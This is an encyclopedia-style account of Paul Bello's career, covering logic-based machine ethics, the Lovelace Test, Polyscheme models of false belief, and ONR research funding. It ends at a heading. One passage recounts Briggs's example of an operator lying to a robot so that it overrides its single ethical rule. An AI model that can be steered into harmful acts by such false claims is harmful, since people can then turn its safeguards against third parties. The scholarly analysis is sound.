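# Paul Bello: career and main works, from Rensselaer to the Naval Research Laboratory

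## Education at Rensselaer and logic-based machine ethics

Paul F. Bello is an American cognitive scientist. He builds computer models of the human mind, and much of his work concerns what a machine would need to tell right from wrong and act on it. Since his student years he has worked for US military research organizations: the Air Force Research Laboratory, then the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds research for the Navy, and then the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), where the Navy's own scientists work.

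Bello earned all his degrees at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a technical university in Troy, New York. The author note to Bello and Bridewell's *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (2017) lists a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and philosophy, a master's in computer science and a doctorate in cognitive science. Papers and announcements give only approximate dates for his posts.

| Institution | Dates on record |
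|---|---|
| Rensselaer | papers of 2001 and May 2006 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | papers of 2006 and 2007 |
| ONR, where he directed the cognitive science program | by 2010, still there in May 2014 |
| NRL, where he directed the Interactive Systems Section in 2017 | by 2015 |

RPI's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong* names Bello as the ONR program officer in charge of a grant on moral robots that Rensselaer, his old university, shared with Tufts and others.

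His main collaborator at Rensselaer was Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist. Bringsjord's page on Academic Tree, a genealogy site with user-submitted entries, lists Bello as his graduate student, with the year 2005. No second source confirms the adviser or the year, and the thesis title is unknown. The two later worked together on a paper about moral machines in 2013 and on another, with John Licato, in 2015.

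Bringsjord uses logic-based AI, also called logicist AI. Programmers write a machine's knowledge as formal statements, a program called a theorem prover draws conclusions by fixed rules, and the machine acts on what it can prove. Given "Mary loves Tom" and "whenever x loves y, y loves x", a prover can assume that Tom does not love Mary, derive a contradiction, and conclude that he does. A person can check every line of the proof. A machine-learning system instead adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody can read its reasons from those numbers in the same way.

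Bello's later work relies on a different tool, the cognitive architecture. This is a computer program that embodies a general theory of how perception, memory, reasoning and action fit together in a mind, whereas a theorem prover need not resemble a mind. Bello and Bridewell describe Soar, a long-running example, as working in cycles. In each cycle, it combines perceptual input with stored knowledge and selects a single operation to carry out. When it cannot select one, it simulates the alternatives in a side process.

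### The Lovelace Test

Bello's first notable paper with Bringsjord was *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), written with David Ferrucci of IBM, who later led the team behind the quiz-playing computer Watson. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci complained that this setup rewards trickery, and that people who build programs for it know they are fooling the judge with shallow manipulation of symbols.

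They took their alternative from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to *originate* anything". *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives the full definition. An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes if and only if:

1. A produces some output o.
2. A did not produce o through a fluke of the hardware, and can repeat the processes that led to it.
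3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

The last condition matters most because it makes the judge the person who knows how the program works, rather than a stranger whom a clever program can fool. Alan Turing had answered Lovelace by pointing out that computers often take us by surprise. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci thought this answer superficial, since a programmer's surprise may come from carelessness or a limited grasp of the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sides with Turing, arguing that people originate something in nearly every conversation by producing new and fitting sentences, so a test of conversation already tests for origination.

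A more damaging objection is that no machine could ever pass. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that anyone able to build a machine could also, given enough time, explain its output. This includes learning systems, because the designer could work out what data would have led to the output. If that is right, we learn nothing about any particular machine from the test. Riedl's replacement doesn't depend on whether the designer can explain the output. A human evaluator asks for an artifact that meets certain constraints (for instance, a story with an alien abduction and a helpful talking cat) and checks whether the machine has met them. A referee vetoes requests that an average person couldn't fulfill.

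Modern neural networks also challenge the test, because their makers cannot say in detail how they reach a given output. The interviewer in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) raised a celebrated move by AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. Bringsjord granted that such systems are black boxes but denied that they pass, arguing that Go is an intrinsically easy task whose perfect solution humans can define. That may be fair about Go, but none of the test's three conditions concerns the difficulty of the task, so Bringsjord was in effect adding a fourth. He said that a good novel, free of pre-stored passages, would get his attention. Language models now write long fiction on request, and whether they pass depends on how detailed an "explanation" must be, which the definition doesn't specify.

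### Robots that act on proofs

By 2005 the collaborators had moved from machine creativity to machine ethics. "Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic", by Konstantine Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello, was among the papers at that autumn's symposium on machine ethics, held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005). In slides from the following February, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), Bringsjord summarized the problem: "If these robots behave immorally, we are killed, or worse."

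Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello gave the fullest statement of the method a few months later in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), partly funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory. They proposed that robots perform only actions the robots can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Deontic logic is the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

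People first select an ethical code, which can be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a mixture. The three authors take no side. Logicians then translate the code into formulas and add others that describe general truths about time, events and actions, and particular facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital. A theorem prover works from all these formulas, and every meaningful act requires a proof that it is at least permissible. If the prover cannot settle a case, the robot suspends its behavior while human overseers work out the answer with an interactive reasoning program. To help the overseers, the authors insist on proofs in the style that mathematicians and philosophers use, since most people cannot follow the more mechanical kind.

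Bello and his coauthors favored logic because ethicists already state their theories in sentences and argue from them, and because logic has a long record of success in computer science. Their best argument is about trust. A robot that has passed every test may still fail the next case, but a proof guarantees correct behavior if its premises are true. They also held that machines could not work directly with ordinary language, so nobody could simply give a robot Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Language models have made that premise outdated, but the argument about trust still holds, because a model's ability to read an instruction does not prove that it will comply.

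Standard deontic logic adds one operator to ordinary logic, written here as Ought(P), for "it ought to be the case that P". Besides the tautologies of ordinary logic it has two axioms (the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not"):

- Ought(P → Q) → (Ought(P) → Ought(Q))
- Ought(P) → ¬Ought(¬P)

The second forbids contradictory duties. One rule of inference lets one infer Q from P and P → Q, and the other lets one infer Ought(P) once P has been proved. This system doesn't assign duties to particular agents, so it is a poor fit for robots. The authors therefore used a logic by the philosopher John Horty, for which Murakami had supplied axioms. It has operators for "agent a sees to it that P" and "agent a ought to see to it that P".

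### The hospital example

Their worked example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, then fourteen years in the future. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but likely to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in great pain and needs a very expensive drug. R1 could switch off H1's life support without authorization to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay H2's drug to save the hospital money.

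The authors rank the four possible outcomes with plus and minus signs to avoid suggesting that anyone must measure them in units of utility. In the best outcome, H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the drug on time. It is bad if only the drug is late, worse if only the life support ends, and worst if both happen. Four ethical codes are candidates to govern the robots, and the overseers use the prover to check whether the best outcome follows from each one.

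| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ought to end life support | No |
| O | R2 ought not to delay the drug | No |
| J* | As J, and R2 ought to delay the drug | No |
| O* | As O, and R1 ought not to end life support | Yes |

(The paper's English gloss on J* has R1 delaying the drug. This is a slip, and the formula correctly has R2.)

The proof for O* is short. O* includes O, under which R2 ought not to delay the drug, and adds that R1 ought not to end life support. If both robots do what they ought, neither harm occurs, which is the best outcome. The proof fails under O alone because O does not restrain R1.

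In the formal version, the assumption that both robots do what they ought covers only what Bringsjord and colleagues call stringent obligations, where an agent is obliged to see to it that it is obliged. The table's codes contain only simple obligations, and the step from simple to stringent is left to human overseers and their interactive prover. In this example the prover compares whole codes against a ranking of outcomes that people have already drawn up, rather than showing that a single act is permissible, as the method is advertised to do. All the moral judgment is therefore in the ranking and the codes. Bringsjord and colleagues meant to supply technology for whatever ethics the overseers prefer, so a proof does not protect against overseers who prefer J.

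They also acknowledged that provers slow down as a logic becomes more expressive, but they expected no application to need more than about four million formulas, which they thought manageable. They called their approach "impotent" where humans cannot write down an ethical code at all, and in such cases they advised against deploying robots in life-or-death situations.

The hardest problem was that people break their obligations, and standard deontic logic copes badly when they do. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had shown this in 1963, and the authors gave his puzzle a medical setting. Let s be "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t be "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate":

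1. Ought(s)
2. Ought(s → t)
3. ¬s → Ought(¬t)
4. ¬s

All four lines can easily be true together. Jones ought to operate, and he ought to announce it if he does. If he isn't going to operate, he ought not to announce it. He doesn't operate. But the first axiom turns line 2 into Ought(s) → Ought(t), which with line 1 gives Ought(t), while lines 3 and 4 give Ought(¬t). The second axiom forbids having both, so one surgeon's ordinary failure to do his duty produces a contradiction. Other deontic logics avoid this, and the authors were trying to adapt and mechanize them.

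### Deception and the limits of proof

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs, then at Tufts University, focused on the same admission about human failings. He was willing to assume that the logicists had a perfect ethical reasoner, but argued that it would still depend on a description of the situation, and that an incorrect description would lead the robot to act wrongly.

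To keep the ethics trivial, Briggs imagined a robot with a single rule, which is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. But if it is told to drive straight ahead while facing the tower, it obeys and knocks the tower down, because nobody has programmed it to infer that driving forward will cause a collision. The programmers can add that inference, but there are endless others (a neighboring tower might topple into the red one), and a robot that tried to check them all would never move. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without checking every one.

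The operator then starts lying to the robot. A robot that believes everything it is told accepts that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. An improved model trusts its own sensors, but it still knocks the tower down when the operator falsely claims that the owner has given it away. A third model stops believing anyone who has given it an unethical order. This protects it from liars, but a user who gave such an order after forgetting who owned which tower can no longer explain the mistake. Briggs concluded that a robot must be able to infer what its operators believe and intend, at least to distinguish malicious orders from mistaken ones.

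The logicists have an answer, whose elements they set out more fully in Nallur, Dennis and colleagues' *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023). There, Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu start from the thesis that any agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. Their remedy, much as in 2006, is to choose an ethical theory and a code, formalize them, and automate the proofs. But the formal language is much richer, with operators for knowing, believing, perceiving, intending and communicating. It treats "the operator said that the tower is green" and "the tower is green" as separate statements, and a robot may not simply infer one from the other. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu even use the example of premeditated murder, a principle that nobody can apply without facts about the killer's state of mind. They thus agree with Briggs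 that ethical judgment requires a grasp of other minds, but they hold that logic can express it. They also argue that automating machine ethics by machine learning alone is mathematically impossible, because ethical principles are declarative statements that learned numbers cannot express.

This deals with the gullible robot better than with the misinformed one. A robot whose language can express "the operator is lying" must still judge whether that is true, using perception and guesses about people. Testing seems to be the only way to vouch for those, and it yields the kind of evidence described as unreliable in the 2006 paper. A robot that reasons validly from a false report of who owns the tower will still knock the cans to the floor. Bringsjord has kept working on the problem, and Academic Tree lists a 2024 paper of his on inductive logics "with coverage of compromised perception".

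Bello had been working on the missing part since well before Briggs wrote, and by 2006 he was publishing with Nicholas Cassimatis, who designed the cognitive architecture Polyscheme, on how people work out what others believe. Briggs cited a chapter by Marcello Guarini and Bello to support the claim that a military robot must infer people's intentions to tell combatants from noncombatants.

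## Computer models of how people understand other minds

Bello's papers with Cassimatis are about mindreading, which means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others to predict and explain what they do. Psychologists also call it theory of mind. Bello began this work at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, while Cassimatis was in the cognitive science department at Rensselaer. No source shows that Cassimatis supervised Bello's doctorate there.

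The standard test of mindreading in children is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. Children hear a story in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate on the kitchen counter and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to the cabinet. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look for it. Typically, three-year-olds say the cabinet, where the chocolate is, and four-year-olds say the counter.

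Psychologists disagreed about what changes between those ages. According to theory theory, children build a theory, as scientists do, of how seeing, believing and wanting lead people to act. According to simulation theory, children imagine themselves in another person's place and use their own reasoning to work out what that person would do. Bello and Cassimatis (2006), in *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition*, complained that both sides used words like "belief" and "representation" so loosely that the same experiments could support either. They thought that building a working program would force everyone to be precise.

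### Polyscheme

They built their program in Polyscheme, the cognitive architecture that Cassimatis had described in his 2002 doctoral thesis at MIT. It consists of modules called specialists, each with its own way of storing and processing information. A specialist for categories might use a tree, and one for time a graph of constraints. To exchange results they need a common format, which is a proposition such as:

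Location(cookie, A, t1, R)

This means the cookie is at place A at time t1 in world R. R is the real world as the program perceives it. Other letters stand for worlds that are imagined, past, future or contrary to fact.

Each proposition has two grades of evidence, one for and one against, on a scale from "maybe" to "certainly". In *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs*, Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis gave the example of whether John likes Mary. At first the evidence is "maybe" on both sides. Then someone finds a note in which John tells a friend about his affection for Mary, and the evidence in favor rises to "certainly".

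Polyscheme has a single focus of attention, so all its specialists evaluate the same proposition at once. The system then combines their evaluations and sends the result back to every specialist. The Stroop effect inspired this design. People are slow to name the color of a word's ink when the word spells a different color, which suggests that reading and color recognition run at the same time and interfere with each other.

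### Susan and the moved cookie

The 2006 model handles a version of the false-belief task in which a cookie moves and the program must predict where a woman named Susan will search. Bello and Cassimatis simplified the story by giving Susan a blindfold instead of having her leave the room:

1. At t1 the program sees the cookie at place A, and Susan knows it is there.
2. From t2 to t5 Susan wears the blindfold.
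3. At t4 the program sees the cookie at place B.
4. At t6 the blindfold is off, and Susan wants the cookie.

To work out what Susan thinks, the program creates a new world, w, and links it to her with a relation called MindOf. Facts that are certain in the real world, R, become only likely in w, which allows for Susan being wrong about them. In an ordinary imagined world, they would stay certain.

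The next two rules concern perception. People in blindfolds cannot perceive locations, and when a person cannot perceive something, seeing it adds no knowledge to the world that represents that person's mind. The program's own sighting of the cookie at B therefore leaves w unchanged. Since objects tend to stay where they are, the cookie in w is still at A at t6. Under the last rule, a person who wants an object will search for it where it is located in that person's mind, so the program predicts that Susan will search at A.

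To model a three-year-old, Bello and Cassimatis removed the MindOf relation and the world that goes with it, and changed the last rule. Under the new rule, which refers only to the real world, a person who wants an object searches where it is, provided that the person has seen it there.

They tried the simple rule on an experiment that Bartsch and Wellman published in 1988, which seemed to show that younger children already understand belief. Susan sees a marker on the kitchen table as she leaves for work, but not the one on the living-room shelf. Children are asked where she will look when she comes home wanting a marker. The rule gives the right answer, the table, in one step and without referring to Susan's mind. So a child could pass this test without understanding that people can be mistaken.

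This is a good argument about the marker experiment, but it is incomplete as an account of three-year-olds because the paper never applies the simple rule to the moved cookie. The rule as printed would give no answer in that case, since the cookie is now at B and Susan has never seen it there. Real three-year-olds do answer, and they usually name the object's actual location.

Bello and Cassimatis also concluded that children can pass the false-belief task without any concept of belief. In the imagined world w, the cookie is simply in a different place, and nothing in the program is labeled a belief about it. A theory theorist could reply that a state of affairs tied to one person, which may be false and which guides what that person does, is what most people mean by a belief. The program does show how little the task requires. By Bello and Cassimatis's count, the four-year-old differs from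 the three-year-old by one new rule, one altered rule, and the use of imagined worlds to represent minds. Children already use imagined worlds when they pretend.

### Learning where to look

The 2006 paper left open how a child gets from one stage to the other. Bello took this up in 2007 with Cassimatis and Perrin Bignoli, a colleague at the Air Force laboratory, and they gave a quite different answer. Three-year-olds, they now claimed, already know everything they need. Both age groups use the same five rules:

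- An agent with a line of sight to an object knows where it is.
- An object at one location is not anywhere else.
- An object will probably stay where it is.
- An agent who can see an object now will probably still see it a moment later.
- An agent who wants an object reaches for it where the agent knows it to be.

In this model, when Polyscheme notices an agent, Sue, it imagines a world in which it and Sue are the same person, and fills that world with its own beliefs, slightly weakened. After Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside, the cookie is moved to jar B. In the imagined world, the program's view of the cookie in jar B counts as Sue's, which conflicts with her last view of it in jar A. A three-year-old chooses jar B, while a four-year-old notices the conflict, shifts attention to Sue's line of sight, and uses that to work out the location again.

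In the model, children learn this shift from their mistakes. Each time a prediction about somebody fails, the program records which propositions were involved and gradually associates differences in line of sight with failed predictions. When such a difference recurs, the program focuses on the proposition that names the other person. Bello and colleagues suspected that the skill comes late because small children seldom have to track what they see and what someone else sees at the same time.

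The model is closest to simulation theory, but it addresses an objection that Bello and colleagues raised against that theory. Imagining that you are Maxi does not tell you that he thinks the chocolate is on the counter. You also need to know what he could see, and simulation is supposed to work without much knowledge of that sort. Bello and colleagues supplied this knowledge as ordinary rules about objects and sight. They also objected that theory theory seems to require a new theory for every person we meet, though we easily attribute beliefs to strangers.

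They also criticized a rival 2006 model by Noah Goodman and colleagues, in which a child starts with the theory that people believe whatever is true. Failed predictions then lead the child to a theory in which belief depends on what people have seen. Bello and colleagues objected that children understand very early that seeing affects knowing, so learning this cannot explain the change at age four. The objection also applies to Bello's own model of the year before, in which three-year-olds differ from four-year-olds partly because they lack a rule connecting perception to other minds.

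The two Polyscheme models thus give opposite explanations of the same behavior. Bello and Cassimatis worked through the cookie and marker tasks with the 2006 model and reported using it for two related tests. The 2007 paper covers only the false-belief task. Neither paper compares its model's answers with children's, and the 2007 paper does not report how many mistakes the program needs before it learns. The models show that certain mechanisms are enough to produce the right answer, but they cannot show that children use them.

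### How to judge a model of the mind

In 2008 Cassimatis, Bello and the AI researcher Pat Langley defended this way of working. They argued that a model of higher cognition should be able to reason, solve problems, converse and learn as well as people do, across a wide range of situations and with few mechanisms. They said that matching the numbers from an experiment is useful but doesn't measure any of these qualities. They recommended building models inside cognitive architectures, extending what the models can do, looking for structure that different domains share, and explaining several phenomena with one model. They also considered AI research a way to understand the mind.

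Polyscheme does well by these standards, since Cassimatis had already used it to reason about physical objects and parse English sentences. A program that matches one experiment perfectly but can do nothing else is a poor theory of the mind. But the standards cannot settle whether three-year-olds lack a rule or fail to attend. Both models run in the same architecture and give the right answer about the cookie, so choosing between them requires data from children.

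Laura Hiatt and Gregory Trafton, of the Naval Research Laboratory, where Bello later worked, took a middle position in *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind*. They cited the 2008 paper and agreed that a good fit to the data does not prove that a model resembles the mind. But between two models that both perform the task, they preferred the one that also fits the data.

Hiatt and Trafton's own model uses a different architecture, ACT-R. It starts by answering every question about Sally, who plays Maxi's part in their version, with the object's true location. After wrong answers, it begins to check whether Sally knew about the move. The check's success depends partly on a number representing brain maturation, which Hiatt and Trafton raised from 0.5 at the start to 0.95 at 68 months. They tested simulated children aged 32 to 92 months, and the share of correct answers rose much as it does in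 a large meta-analysis by Henry Wellman and colleagues. In the meta-analysis, children are as likely to be right as wrong at 44 months, and the odds of a right answer then nearly triple each year.

Hiatt and Trafton compared their model with more evidence than Bello did with either of his. But they decided how much training counts as a year of childhood (about two trials) only after comparing their results with the meta-analysis, so the match is partly a result of that choice.

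In the meta-analysis, children did better when the experimenter stressed that Sally was away, which fits Bello's 2007 explanation that their difficulty is attention. However, the reminder helped about equally at every age. It should have helped younger children most if they know the rules and merely look in the wrong place.

### Introspection

Bello left the Air Force laboratory between the 2007 paper and October 2008. *Support for the 30th Annual Meeting of the Cognitive Science Society* (Sanchez, 2008), a final report on a grant for student attendance, lists him as the sponsor's contact at the Office of Naval Research.

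He continued the work on mindreading there with Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada. *Introspection and Mindreading as Mental Simulation* (Bello and Guarini, 2010) is about how knowing your own mind relates to knowing someone else's. Some philosophers hold that people use the same process for both, while others think introspection is a separate faculty.

Bello and Guarini proposed that people use the same mechanism to understand other minds and to introspect. To infer another person's mental states, Polyscheme simulates a world in which it is that person, weakens the beliefs it carries over, checks for differences between itself and the other person, and overrides its own beliefs wherever they differ. To introspect, it simulates a world in which it is itself, so there are no differences to override and its beliefs carry over at full strength. Thinking about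 your past or future self works like thinking about another person, since your beliefs may be different at those times.

This explains well why introspection feels easier than mindreading, since every override takes effort, but it explains less well why introspection feels more certain. Someone who thinks it will probably rain is quite certain of *thinking* so, but not certain that it will rain. The model carries over the belief about rain with the same "probably" attached, and doesn't represent the person's certainty about having that belief.

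Bello and Guarini acknowledged that the paper was a sketch. They suggested that damage to the mechanism might reproduce some features of autism and schizophrenia, but called these ideas "wild speculations" that they had not implemented. They later edited a special issue of the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* on computer models of mindreading. Their call for papers, in Logic List's *CfP special issue of 'Cognitive Systems' on Computational Models of Mindreading*, set a September 2012 deadline and included moral cognition among the abilities that mindreading makes possible.

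### Do people track beliefs automatically?

By then new experiments had cast doubt on the idea that children start to understand false beliefs at about four. In 2010 Ágnes Kovács and colleagues reported in *Science* that adults, and even seven-month-old infants, keep track of other people's beliefs when they have no reason to. The adults saw films in which a ball rolls behind a screen while a cartoon character watches. The character leaves, and the ball may move again. The character then returns, the screen drops, and the participant presses a key when they see the ball.

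The character's beliefs are irrelevant to this task. Yet participants who thought the ball had gone detected it faster if the character believed it was still there. They were slowest when neither they nor the character expected the ball.

In *Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection*, Bello (2011) used Polyscheme to model the adult experiments. The program keeps one world for its own view and another for the character's, and rules stop events the character missed from entering the character's world. This correction is present from the start, whereas children in the 2007 model had to learn it.

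The important addition is that the rules for choosing an action apply in both worlds. If the ball is behind the screen in either world, the program presses the key while the screen is still half lowered. If it is in neither world, the program uses extra processing cycles on the possibility that the ball is somewhere unknown, and waits until the screen is fully down. Bello admitted that letting other people's false beliefs influence our actions looks like a bad design. He suggested that it helps in conversation, where we choose each remark assuming that the listener believed the last one.

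Bello disclaimed any attempt at a quantitative fit, but he reported correlations between the program's cycles and rough estimates of the human reaction times:

| Kovács experiment | What returns at the end | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The character | 0.939 | 0.031 |
| 2 | A pile of boxes in the character's place | 0.689 | 0.156 |
| 3 | A pile of boxes, with no character at any stage | 0.968 | 0.016 |

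Each correlation uses only four data points, one per combination of beliefs. The p-values match a one-sided test. A two-sided test would double them, raising the first experiment's p-value to 0.06. Bello also wrote that the program needs fewer cycles in experiment 3, where there is no second mind to simulate, but the figures he gave are higher, at 343 and 419 cycles compared with 300 to 330 in experiment 2.

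A bigger problem is that the human result may not be about beliefs. In *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, Phillips and colleagues (2015) reproduced the adult effect and traced it to a detail of the procedure. Participants had to press another key when the character left, to prove that they were paying attention, and the character left at different times in different films. In 13 experiments, the effect appeared when only the timing of this check varied and vanished when only the character's beliefs varied. The team did not retest infants and said their results were not conclusive evidence against automatic mindreading in adults.

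They also found that the effect of the character's belief reversed depending on what the participant believed. Neither Kovács's theory nor Bello's model predicts this pattern. Once Bello's program expects the ball, the character's belief makes no real difference to when the program presses the key.

In *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues at Ghent University then made every event happen at the same moment in all the films and kept the attention check where it had been. They analyzed data from 57 students and found the original effect again. Students who thought the ball was gone still detected it faster when the character believed it was there. The team argued that Phillips and colleagues, by dropping or postponing the check, may have let people stop watching the character at the crucial moment. They also listed earlier studies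 that had found the effect, including Kovács's own brain-imaging follow-up, *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, in which participants pressed no key when the character left.

Results from other tasks are less favorable. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* describes a preregistered study in which an agent puts on a transparent or opaque blindfold while an object moves between two boxes. Participants must remember which kind of blindfold it is to know what the agent can see. The results went against automatic tracking. Experiments that record where people look have also had trouble replicating. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* reports that the only false-belief condition that had replicated reliably was one in which people could succeed by looking at the last place the object had been.

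Timing alone therefore cannot explain the effect that Bello modeled, but it is uncertain whether adults track other people's beliefs automatically in general. His 2011 model depends on automatic tracking because its action rules let someone else's belief trigger a key press directly. His earlier models do not, because in them the program reasons about another person's belief only to predict what that person will do.

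## Funding and studying moral cognition at the Office of Naval Research

Bello was a program officer at the Office of Naval Research. Program officers set a research program's aims, select projects and oversee grants, so they shape a field largely through other people's work. Bello also kept publishing, including later papers on mindreading and one with Bringsjord on how to make machines moral.

### What the program sought

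*Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design*, an undated Office of Naval Research fact sheet that lists Bello as its contact, describes the kind of research he was looking for. The agency wanted computer models of the entire cognitive system, from perception to action, that were consistent with findings in psychology and neuroscience. It had already funded work on cognitive architectures for more than 20 years. That funding had helped produce tutoring software for Defense Department schools and models of naval operators for testing new displays.

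The open problems on the fact sheet are close to Bello's own research. One is how to represent mental states inside an architecture, including "intention recognition beyond activity recognition". For example, a machine would have to recognize whether a running man is fleeing or chasing someone, not just that he is running. Others are how to combine symbolic reasoning with neural networks and how to model memory for events. The agency hoped for machines that track what their users believe and want, and for autonomous systems that can reason about adversaries in battle.

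Morality is absent from the fact sheet but prominent in the slides of a talk Bello gave at a European conference on the social and ethical aspects of cognitive systems. The slides are undated, but EUCog, the research network that held the conference, reproduces audience messages about the talk posted on October 24, 2013. *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* lists moral judgment, dialogue and reasoning about mental states among the long-term objectives of Bello's program.

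Bello dismissed the state of the art as "point solutions" because programmers were formalizing regulations, rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict, and none of the results had general moral competence or common sense. This criticism also applies to much of his own 2006 logicist method, which relies on a code written in advance. He now wanted researchers to study and formalize how people handle moral concepts, emotions, explanations and judgments. He thought the field needed moral psychologists, neuroscientists, developmental psychologists and experimental philosophers, who run surveys and experiments on philosophical questions, to do this.

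Bello's main example was blame. A slide credited to Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, connects blame with beliefs, desires, intentions, obligations, negligence and counterfactual reasoning (about what would have happened otherwise). If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, we decide how much to blame her by asking whether she knew, whether she meant to, whether she could have prevented it and whether it was her job to check. According to EUCog, Bello told the audience that machines need a model of blame to understand what others think of their choices. On this view, moral competence depends on the mindreading he had been modeling since 2006.

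### The argument of "On How to Build a Moral Machine"

Bello and Bringsjord, in *On How to Build a Moral Machine* (2013), gave the philosophical case for this program. Their paper appeared in the journal *Topoi*, and its argument has four steps:

1. A machine that makes moral judgments must use concepts such as free will, person, moral agent (someone who can do right or wrong) and moral patient (someone who can be wronged).
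2. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of these concepts, and no agreement is in sight.
3. The machine should also be able to explain itself to the people it works with. Bello and Bringsjord saw no hope of a machine that does this and also always does the right thing according to some general ethical theory.
4. Machine ethicists should therefore make their theories consistent with data on human moral cognition. They should study folk concepts, meaning the notions of free will or personhood that ordinary people use, and ask how these depend on the architecture of the human mind.

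The first two steps are hard to dispute. A rescue robot must treat some of the things in a burning building as persons, and its programmers have no agreed definition of a person to use. The third step is a change from 2006, when the logicists hoped for both a guarantee of correct behavior and proofs that people could follow. Bello and Bringsjord also rejected the rational-actor models they found throughout philosophical ethics. These models describe an idealized agent who always chooses the option it judges best, which poorly describes the people a robot would have to explain itself to.

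To show how the research might go, Bello and Bringsjord modeled people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. People disagree, for example, about whether a man who flinches at a loud noise moved his own arm or whether only his reflexes did. The two suggested that much of the disagreement about such cases comes from how mindreading interacts with the way the mind organizes its concepts.

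Bello and Bringsjord started from Bello's 2007 model of mindreading and added constraints from the theory of psychological distance, by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. According to this theory, people think more abstractly about things that are hypothetical or remote in time, in space or socially. For example, someone might think of a move as "a fresh start" a year ahead, but think about boxes the day before. The theory bears on mindreading because other people are more distant from us than we are from ourselves. Bello and Bringsjord called their results initial, and presented them as a way to learn about cognitive architecture and to interpret studies of folk concepts more systematically.

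The theory was an uncertain basis for a model of moral intuitions. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope had reported that people judge both good and bad behavior more extremely when it is distant than when it is near. In *Construal levels and moral judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) prompted people in four experiments to think more abstractly or more concretely, and found the opposite effect, with concrete thinking making moral judgments more extreme. If psychologists disagree about the direction of the effect, a modeler who includes it can fit either set of intuitions by changing its sign.

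### Should a machine learn morals from people?

An obvious objection to the fourth step of the argument is that human moral intuitions may be biased or simply wrong. A philosopher's story in Bello's own slides illustrates the problem. Juliet, a white professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that the races are equal. Yet her unguarded reactions are systematically racist, and Black students never look bright to her. Bello asked his audience what Juliet believes, what she thinks she believes, and whether a Black student should trust her. He used the story to show how hard it is to attribute beliefs, but it also raises a problem for anyone who builds machines from data on human judgment. Juliet's arguments and her reactions are both data, and a programmer cannot determine from the data alone which to copy.

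Other machine ethicists have made the same point. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who founded one of the field's first research programs, want ethical machines that do not rest on "imperfect" human behavior (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues 2021, in *Towards Moral Machines*). The AI researcher Olson objects that a machine that gets its norms purely from examples would have good norms only by luck. Given different data, it would hold different norms just as firmly. Olson's examples include Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that internet users taught to post racist abuse, and a 2017 model by Vasanth Sarathy and colleagues of how robots could learn norms. That model came from the research group that Bello's agency was funding.

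Bello and Bringsjord wanted data on human cognition only to constrain theories of machine ethics, which is less than the objection assumes. A constraint can rule out designs without dictating a verdict. A robot that must explain why it left someone behind needs to know what people mean by "it couldn't have done otherwise", even if people apply the phrase unfairly. The argument therefore works for the concepts a machine uses and the explanations it gives, but not for its decisions. A machine can understand Juliet perfectly and still need a reason not to grade like her. That reason has to come from ethics, where Bello and Bringsjord expected no agreement.

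*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) also rejects the idealized reasoner, but draws a different lesson from the limits of real minds. It describes moral problems by breadth (how many beings count) and depth (how much inference it takes to work out how their interests interact). An agent with limited resources has to trade one for the other. Ethical theories then become efficient strategies for different kinds of problem, and a machine's moral alignment depends on how much reasoning capacity it has and how it allocates that capacity, rather than on imitating human judgments. On this approach, researchers could still study human moral cognition as one example of how a limited agent copes, without treating human judgments as the standard.

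### The 2014 grant

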